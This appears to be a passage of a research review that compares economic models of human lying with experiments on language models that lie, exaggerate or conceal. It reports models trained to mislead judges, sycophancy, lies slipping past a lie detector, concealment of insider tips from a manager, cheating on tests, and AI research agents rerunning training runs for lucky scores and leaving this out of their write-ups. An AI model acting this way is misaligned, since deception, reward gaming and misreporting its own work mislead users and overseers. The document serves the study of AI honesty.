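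Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared an equal penalty with a graded one, using the number of false claims in a long answer as the measure of size. Their all-or-nothing reward was 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise, so one false claim cost as much as ten. Their graded reward depended on the share of claims that the evidence supported. They also tried a judge, another language model, that rated the overall quality of the answer. The results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were:

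| Reward | False claims in long answers | Score on a test of general helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Graded | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |

The equal and graded penalties reduced false claims by similar amounts, but the graded one made the answers less useful. The model could raise its share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements or by replacing details with generalities. We can't tell from these averages whether the graded penalty also left more answers with one or two errors, which would be the closest thing to partial lying. The evidence that graded penalties produce an analogue of the size cost is mostly mathematical so far.

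### Moderate lies without any aversion to lying

Developers usually add another penalty, for straying from the original model, because a model trained on reward alone can drift into text that scores well but is useless. For each answer, the penalty is β × ln(new probability / old probability), where β sets its strength. Training then maximises the average reward minus the average penalty.

At the best solution, the reward minus this penalty is the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability to the first would improve the total. Rearranging gives

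new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) gives the formula in this form. When β is small, training pulls the model only weakly towards the original, so the reward influences it strongly.

Suppose that a model can tell the truth, a moderate lie or a maximal lie, and that a flawed reward pays more for bigger lies:

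| | Truth | Moderate lie | Maximal lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Old probability | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| New probability, β = 1 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% |
| New probability, β = 0.5 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| New probability, β = 0.25 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

At a β of 0.5, the model tells more moderate lies than maximal ones, although the maximal lie earns twice as much. Nothing in the reward penalises lying. Moderate lies are more common because the original model told them nine times as often as maximal ones. Someone who saw only the answers might wrongly conclude that the model avoids large lies. As β falls, the share of moderate lies peaks at about 32% and then shrinks towards zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limit as β approaches zero, where the model gives only the highest-reward answers among those the original model could have given.

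The condition behind the formula resembles the one in Khalmetski and Sliwka's model, where all the lies that people tell are worth the same amount, *W*. In their model, a claim becomes less attractive as more liars choose it, because it looks more suspicious, whereas here an answer becomes less attractive as its probability rises above its old value. Both processes spread lies over several claims, but only the one in their model needs an audience.

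The pull towards the original model can look like a size cost, because it discourages rare answers and large lies are often rare. At a β of 0.5, the moderate lie in the example has a handicap of 0.5 × ln(1/0.09) = 1.2 and the maximal lie has one of 2.3. A surprising truth that the original model gave only 1% of the time would also have a handicap of 2.3. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking questions with improbable true answers. A size cost would still favour claims close to the truth, while the pull would favour the answers the original model usually gave.

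Chen and colleagues varied β while training a model with their all-or-nothing reward. At 0.003, the model's answers stayed detailed, but at 0.001 it avoided errors by giving very short, uninformative answers. Because the reward favoured accuracy, lowering β made the answers less helpful rather than less honest.

### A judge who cannot see the truth

In the image models, a report's value depends on whether the audience believes it. A reward also depends on belief if it comes from a judge who reads the answer but doesn't know the truth. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are small by current standards. They used models of human preferences to reward answers to reading questions, and a simple imitation of how people test code to reward programs. Then they asked people to judge the results, allowing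 up to three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

Training raised people's approval of the answers by 6 to 9 percentage points and of the programs by 14 points, but it barely changed correctness. Wrong answers had become more convincing. The share of them that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another.

Later experiments found similar effects with other audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. These increases occurred despite instructions to stay truthful. Chen and colleagues' experiment isolates the cause better, because they trained the same model on the judge's ratings and on fact-checks. Training on the ratings made false claims slightly more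 common, while training on fact-checks made them much rarer. In one of their examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the same formula, but their β is the strength of the reward rather than of the penalty. In the notation above, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Suppose that the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, that agreeing earns 0.5 more than correcting the user, and that β is 0.25. Training then raises agreement to 65%. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise agreement to just 7%, so a low starting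 rate keeps agreement fairly rare. In their experiments, rewards often differed between agreeing and correcting answers, and these differences changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they tried.

If an AI system's reward depends only on the judge's opinion, the truth has no separate effect on that reward, just as in the image models without a fixed lying cost. The system should become indifferent to the truth, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a systematic shift in that direction after RLHF.

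When people report a die roll, their audience trusts high claims less if more people lie, but AI training usually lacks this part of the mechanism. A judge that stays the same throughout training does not rate a claim lower, however often the model makes it. Strong training would then push the model towards whichever claim the judge rates highest, and the model would not spread its lies over less suspicious ones. To reproduce the human pattern, developers would have to check some of the model's new answers and retrain the judge on the results, so that overused claims lost credibility.

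Developers can also change what the judge sees. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that the judge rate a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens to a user who follows it. This resembles the change from an unobserved game to an observed one, and should reduce the reward for advice that merely sounds good. Shapira and colleagues would keep the judge the same and subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing.

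### Checks that catch only some claims

Training can also lead a model to tell modest lies simply because they earn the most reward. Suppose a model reports how many of ten tasks it has completed and earns a point for each one it claims. A check examines only claims above eight, and a false claim earns nothing if caught. If the model has completed three tasks, its highest-scoring report is eight, whereas without the check it would be ten. Claiming eight could be mistaken for restraint, although the model stops there only because higher claims are checked.

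In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a reward scheme that required proof for one kind of answer but not the other. A model judged whether short computer programs, some faulty, were correct. Calling a program correct always earned *b*, because tests can reveal a fault but can't prove that a program is correct. Calling it faulty earned *r* only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail.

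If the model finds a working input with probability *p*, the honest verdict on a faulty program gets an average reward of *p* × *r*, while the false verdict always gets *b*. The honest verdict is therefore rewarded more on average when *p* × *r* is greater than *b*. Two code models found working inputs 71% and 74% of the time before this training, so *r* had to be more than about 1.4 times *b*.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run in which *p* × *r* was above *b* ended with mostly false verdicts. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because training improved the model's evidence and so raised *p*. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the model had originally achieved. In one logic task with *p* × *r* at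 95% of *b*, all four runs with a real check recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while honesty collapsed in all four runs with the lottery. When the reward for honest verdicts was very high, with *p* × *r* at three times *b*, the code models made the opposite error and called about half of the correct programs faulty.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. Their simulated judge gave 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. If the detector missed lies at random, lying would earn less on average than telling the truth once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But with a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from the smallest models and 14% from the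 largest. If the detector had still caught 99% of lies after training, that share could not have exceeded 1%. Either training favoured lies that the detector tended to miss, or the detector worked less well on the trained models' answers.

During training, an analogue of image concern is hard to tell apart from an analogue of choosing believable claims, because a judge's suspicion affects the model only by lowering the reward. The difference can appear only later, in how the trained model behaves when suspicion has no consequences. If it still avoids claims that look suspicious, it has an analogue of image concern. If it makes the largest possible claim as soon as it is told in its instructions that nobody will check, its earlier restraint depended on the checks.

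### Whether the analogies mislead

Words such as "cost" and "concern" can make a language model sound like a person resisting temptation. The students in Zurich gave up real francs, whereas a reward is only a number that developers use to adjust a model. Giving the mechanisms four names may also suggest four motives, although they all come from the same process of adjustment. One pattern of answers can have several causes, as with the moderate lies at a β of 0.5.

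The problem that several causes can produce the same behavior is just as serious for people. A cost that rises linearly with the size of the lie produces the same reports as a higher fixed cost, and economists needed new experiments to separate image concern from the other explanations. Identifying an analogue requires the same kind of evidence, because an analogue is defined by how reports respond when a variable changes, not by how they look in a single setting. Language models are easier to study than people in one respect, because a researcher can train copies of the same model with different rewards, as Chen and colleagues did. The analogy is useful for choosing which variables to change, but it provides no evidence about motives.

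Some of a model's false statements show only that it doesn't know the truth, including most of the wrong answers in Wei and colleagues' experiment. But in one of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic tasks, after training had made the model's verdicts mostly false, a simple statistical reading of its internal activity still recovered the right answer. The reward had changed what the model reported without erasing the information. KnownLieBench addresses the possibility of ignorance by asking the neutral question first.

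It is harder to know whether behaviour learned under one reward carries over to other situations. Wei and colleagues used a reward to train models to admit ignorance on factual questions, where a false answer earned nothing extra. This doesn't show that the models would stay honest when they had the right answer and a false one earned more reward.

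## How language models misreport when lying pays

Fully trained language models can play reporting games much like the one in Zurich. A student who rolls a die sees a number before she reports one, but a model may not, so researchers have to set the true value themselves before they can measure a lie.

### A secret number that may not exist

A language model works from the text it is given. If a researcher tells it to roll a die in secret and reply only "done", the text is the same in every run and doesn't record a number. When the researcher later asks for the number, the model produces one on the spot, so there is no earlier roll for it to misreport.

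Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, two models that anyone can download and inspect, store a choice they are told to make secretly. The prompt showed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one. When asked later which they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word. When the user asked for complete honesty, it replied that it had not stored one.

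Models also favour some numbers for no strategic reason. In a guessing game, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) found a bias towards seven in most of the models it tested. If a game paid one euro per point on a scale from one to ten, an economist who compared the reports with an even spread, as Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi did, would mistake the surplus of sevens for partial lying.

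The remedy is to put the true value in the text. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the models kept to a randomly drawn choice about 99% of the time once it was in the conversation.

### Die rolls and tax returns

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 report ten die rolls on behalf of people who earned a cent per point. The experimenters had fixed the rolls to total 35, so lying could add at most 25 cents to a person's earnings. Participants wrote the models' instructions in their own words.

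The models overwhelmingly gave honest reports when the participant wanted them. When she wanted as much money as possible, Llama 3.3 cheated fully, reporting a six for every roll, in 79% of cases, and the other three models did so in 98%. In a second game, the model declared a person's earnings, on which she owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When the participant wanted full cheating, the models declared no earnings in about 60% of cases. People given the same kinds of instruction cheated fully in only about 25% to 40% of cases, although they lost money by refusing.

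These are maximal lies, but the participants asked for them. Instructions that called for partial cheating produced erratic reports, perhaps because the writer's intent was unclear. The experiment therefore shows that these models readily lied on request, but not how large a lie they would choose for themselves. Köbis and colleagues also did not vary the stakes, the odds of a six or the visibility of the rolls.

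Three of the four models still cheated in most cases after being reminded that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. Of the six warnings tested, only a flat prohibition at the end of the participant's message changed this. A fixed cost of lying should not depend much on where a warning appears in the text, so the models' honesty after the prohibition looks more like obedience to the latest instruction.

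Games about promises are harder to compare with the die roll. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) finds that leading models readily break public promises when they gain by it. But the prompt includes the promise, presented as something the model has announced, and an instruction to maximise the model's outcome. The game also has no room for a partial lie, because a promise is either kept or broken.

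### How far models exaggerate

Models chose the size of the lie themselves in an experiment by Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*. The prompt gave the model a true value *i* between 0 and 1 and asked for a message to a receiver, who would then act on some number *a*. The model's payoff was

−(a − i − b)²

so it did best if the receiver acted on a number that was too high by *b*. The researchers set *b* at 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12 and collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

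When *b* was 0, every model reported the true value, *i*. When *b* was above 0, the models added *b* to it. At a *b* of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of *i* + *b*. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff.

An overstatement of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 may look like a partial lie. But if the receiver takes the message at face value, *i* + *b* is the most profitable claim there is, and a larger one would earn less. To see what a size cost would do, suppose that the model also lost *k* × (j − i)² by reporting *j*. Its best overstatement would then be b / (1 + k). With a true value of 0.40 and a *b* of 0.12, that gives:

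| Strength of the size cost, *k* | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best claim | 0.520 | 0.496 | 0.460 | 0.430 |

The models' reports match the first column. They are also hard to reconcile with a fixed cost of lying. A sender who tells the truth and is believed loses b², which is 0.0001 at the smallest bias and 0.0144 at the largest. A model with a fixed cost between those two figures would have told the truth at the smallest bias and lied at the largest, but the models exaggerated in nearly all their reports at both.

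These models may still have some aversion to lying. The prompt states a number, a target above it and a formula, so the models may have treated it as an arithmetic exercise and given the answer. The exaggeration was also easy to undo, because a receiver who has seen enough messages can subtract *b*. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues simulated such a receiver, the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

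Models differ more when they bargain. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) had six models state what a deal was worth to them and counted a statement as a lie if it exceeded the true value by more than 10%. Lies that overstated the value by more than 200 points made up 97% of GPT-5.5's lies and most of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but 6% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 1% of Llama 3.3's.

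This is the clearest case of some models telling small lies where others tell large ones, but several mechanisms could explain it. A modest lie may earn more because a bargainer who names an absurd figure may lose the deal. The small lies also cluster just above the 10% threshold for counting an overstatement as a lie, which suggests that the same models made overstatements just below it that weren't counted. An experimenter could separate a size cost from bargaining tactics by telling the model that the other side will accept any figure.

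### Checks, penalties and listeners who already know

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied a game in which the profitable lie is to understate what influenced an answer. A model answers a question and then reports, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A checker changes one part three times and records the share of changes that alter the answer. It then deducts the square of the difference between that share and the model's report for that part.

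Suppose that every part truly has an influence of 0.5. Three trials can produce a share of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never 0.5, so even an honest report loses 0.083 points on average when someone checks it. The best report then depends on how the checker chooses what to check:

| Average loss per check | Honest report of 0.5 | Report of 0 for every part |
|---|---|---|
| Checks follow the claimed influence | 0.083 | No checks, so no loss |
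| Checks ignore the report | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Under the first rule, a model can avoid all checks by claiming that nothing mattered. Zhang and colleagues told five commercial models the payoffs. When the rule changed, the models switched almost without exception from complete under-reporting to the truth, as one would expect of a taxpayer who cares only about money. Models can therefore respond to how checks depend on their claims, at least when the prompt states the consequences.

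A threatened penalty has a weaker effect in a messier setting. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models sold goods in a simulated market, and researchers checked their descriptions against the goods' true attributes. When the models were under pressure to win sales and had no instruction to be honest, they fabricated attributes in 82% to 99% of cases. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals did not lower the rate much. A warning of a penalty to the seller's reputation lowered it much only for GPT-4.1-mini, to 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 43%. Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%. Two models therefore responded more to consequences than to appeals, although a warning also expresses the user's objection to lying more forcefully than a request does.

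Shkolnikov came closest to repeating the comparison between observed and unobserved games. The model played a trading system that had received a secret tip about a merger and traded on it. Its manager then asked whether it had received inside information. In one version, the prompt said that the manager had already seen the tip. In the other, she knew only what was in the report. The model neither gained nor lost anything by concealing the tip in either version. Shkolnikov measured the probability that the model assigned to the concealing answer before any answer was sampled.

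That probability was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager didn't know. The differences depended heavily on the wording of the question. They were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when it was phrased positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was phrased negatively.

As in the human experiments, a lying cost alone predicts the same amount of concealment whether or not the manager already knows, while image concern predicts less if she does. The simpler explanation that there is no point in hiding what she already knows also predicts less concealment. Because the answers were only yes or no, the experiment can't show whether a better-informed listener changes the size of a lie.

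### Lies that contradict what the model knows

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates lies from errors much as KnownLieBench does, by also asking each model neutral questions. Its main prompts pressure the model to make a false statement, for example in a press release. The statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the model's consistent answers to several neutral questions about the same fact.

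Ren and colleagues ran 1,500 such examples on 30 models that were widely used in early 2025. Among the ten whose rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. These rates make the models look somewhat more honest than they were, because an evasive answer does not count as a lie. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of examples, so more than a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's definite answers were lies.

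The method agrees fairly well with other ways of identifying lies. Human labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of a sample. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its answers matched the automatic labels in 83.6% of cases. Models trained with more computing power answered more accurately without pressure but tended to lie more under pressure.

Another result resembles a fixed cost of lying that differs between models. Ren and colleagues had the models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model favoured honest acts. Models that favoured honest acts more strongly lied less often. But the models also differ in many other ways, and the pressure to lie in MASK is not an amount that a researcher could raise until the model lied.

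MASK also doesn't measure how large a lie is. Some of its facts are numbers, such as the American poverty rate of 11.4% in 2020. A model that believes this figure tells a smaller lie by claiming 10% than by claiming 2%, but the benchmark scores both the same. Anyone could rescore the numerical examples by their distance from the model's belief to look for partial lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives 9 points for a deceptive answer and 6 for a less deceptive one, and finds that at the extremes its answers usually score 9 or 0. But its scale measures how well an answer would deceive, and a small lie may do that better than a large one.

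A model can give a false answer by chance even when it has been shown the correct one, because it draws its answers at random according to the probabilities it assigns them. Shkolnikov showed the two models an equipment log and asked whether it recorded more than five warnings. Under the usual sampling settings, a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, which is roughly 5% of all answers for Gemma and 1% for Qwen, although there was nothing to gain from a false answer. Random errors at this rate could not produce the rates in MASK, but they could account for a handful of apparent partial lies in a die-roll game. A game therefore needs a control version in which every report pays the same.

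### Models that may recognise a test

People lie less when they know that the experimenter can look up their die roll. A model that recognises a test might lie less too, and tests would then make models look more honest than they are in ordinary use. But it might instead treat an artificial scenario as a game in which bluffing is expected, and lie more.

Ren and colleagues tried to avoid both problems. They had people write the pressure prompts and excluded silly or obviously fictional requests, as well as names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which can reveal that a prompt is a test. These precautions may make the scenarios more realistic, but they don't measure how much a model's behaviour depends on whether it takes the scenarios to be real.

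In one version of the trading scenario, Shkolnikov told the models that the character and its portfolio were fictional and that the experiment scored their own performance separately. Changing whether concealment helped or hurt that score shifted the models' preference for concealment by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen. Changing whether concealment helped or hurt the fictional character shifted the preference by 1 and 3 points. A model told about a score may therefore shift its reports towards whatever the score rewards. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because the two stakes were not of equal size and the models registered the character's payoff less reliably.

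Small changes in wording can matter as much. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar line often reduced cheating substantially but didn't end it. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the prompt asked the agent to show its ability against other players instead of asking it to beat the best chess programs. Tests that explicitly forbid cheating may therefore underestimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where users assume honesty and don't ask for it.

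To measure how recognising a test affects a model, a researcher would have to keep the task, payoffs and rules the same and change only the signs that it is a test. Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test is less reliable, for the same reason that asking for its secret number is.

### Overstated results in real work

A model that exaggerates about its own work is closer to what users face than one that misreports a die roll. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and the researchers compared their results with a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen.

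Fable 5 and Sol both made little progress, then reran almost identical training runs so that some would score better by luck. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out.

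On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after allowing for slower training and counting only the legitimate part of the improvement. Some of the gap between the two figures reflects the slower training, so it isn't a clean measure of dishonesty. Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method had produced none.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. The write-ups described the new mechanisms at length but left out the fact that these did little or came from earlier work. MASK scores only explicit falsehoods, so it would not count such omissions. They are closer to the deniable lies in Tergiman and Villeval's card game, which no single card could expose. This evidence does not show that the omissions were strategic, though, since Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the models were cheating intentionally,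 confused or incoherent.

### Copied results and imaginary money

If a model claimed a four after the prompt said it had rolled a one, it might be reproducing a pattern from its training text. The die-roll experiment is famous, so that text probably includes descriptions of the surplus of fours that people reported. The model could then claim a four without any mechanism that makes a four preferable to a five.

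*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tells models what share of people accepted each of several lotteries in an earlier experiment, then offers the models the same lotteries. A similar design could help to detect copying in experiments on lying. Researchers could tell a model that most people had claimed a two. If its reports then moved towards two, it would be copying, whatever the payoffs were.

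Another way is to shuffle which numbers earn which payments, as Gneezy and colleagues did in one of their games. If a three pays the most and a one pays the second most, a model with something like the wish to look honest should sometimes claim a one, while a model that had only learned the published pattern would keep claiming fours.

Raising a model's gain from lying is difficult because the model doesn't receive the bonus its prompt describes. *Artificial Effort* (2026) promised models various sums for completing tasks and found no detectable effect on their performance. That result concerns effort, so a promised payment might still change what a model reports. But if lying stayed the same when the prompt promised 100 dollars instead of one, the model might have a very high cost of lying, or the promise might not work as an incentive.

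Shkolnikov could not settle how payoffs affect concealment, because in the conditions that mattered, the models failed checks on whether they had registered the payoffs correctly. Telling the trading character to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would lose the money, though the effect was smaller, at 3 points instead of 12 for Gemma and 4 instead of 9 for Qwen. The instruction seems to have led the models to play a type of character whose behaviour only partly followed its stated interests.

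### What the four mechanisms predict for a model

Suppose a prompt gives a model a true value and the audience normally sees only the report. The table shows how the model's lies should change under each mechanism. It assumes that the size cost accelerates as the lie grows, and that image concern comes with some fixed cost, which is needed to fit people's behaviour. In the second column, the audience learns the truth but still pays every claim in full. The checks in the last column reduce the payoff of a liar they catch. An asterisk marks a prediction on which the experiments above provide some evidence.

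| | Top claim becomes rarer | Audience sees the truth | Gain rises | Checks disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | No change | No change* | More lies, all maximal* | More lies, all maximal* |
| Size cost | No change | No change* | Longer lies if distance matters, shorter if money does* | Larger lies, some still partial |
| Image concern | More partial lies | Fewer lies, nearly all maximal* | More lies | Some lies stay partial |
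| Believable claims, for gain only | Smaller claims if unlikely ones draw checks | No change* | Larger claims if the fine stays the same | Maximal lies* |

Only eight of the 16 predictions have an asterisk, and that count is generous. The asterisks in the second column are all based on the trading scenario, where yes-or-no answers can't distinguish a partial lie from a maximal one. In the third column, Hasani Balyani and colleagues changed the most profitable claim at the same time as the gain. In the last column, the simulated sellers fabricated more when they weren't warned of penalties, but the researchers counted the fabrications without measuring their size.

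None of these experiments made the top claim less likely to be true, although that change best separates image concern from the two lying costs. A prompt could easily do this by stating that the model has drawn a three, that a ten comes up once in ten draws or once in 100, and that the audience knows these odds and pays any claim. The researcher would also need to ask the model, in separate runs, how suspicious a claim of ten looks at each of the odds. If its answer did not change, there would be no reason to expect its reports to change either, and the test could not measure image concern.
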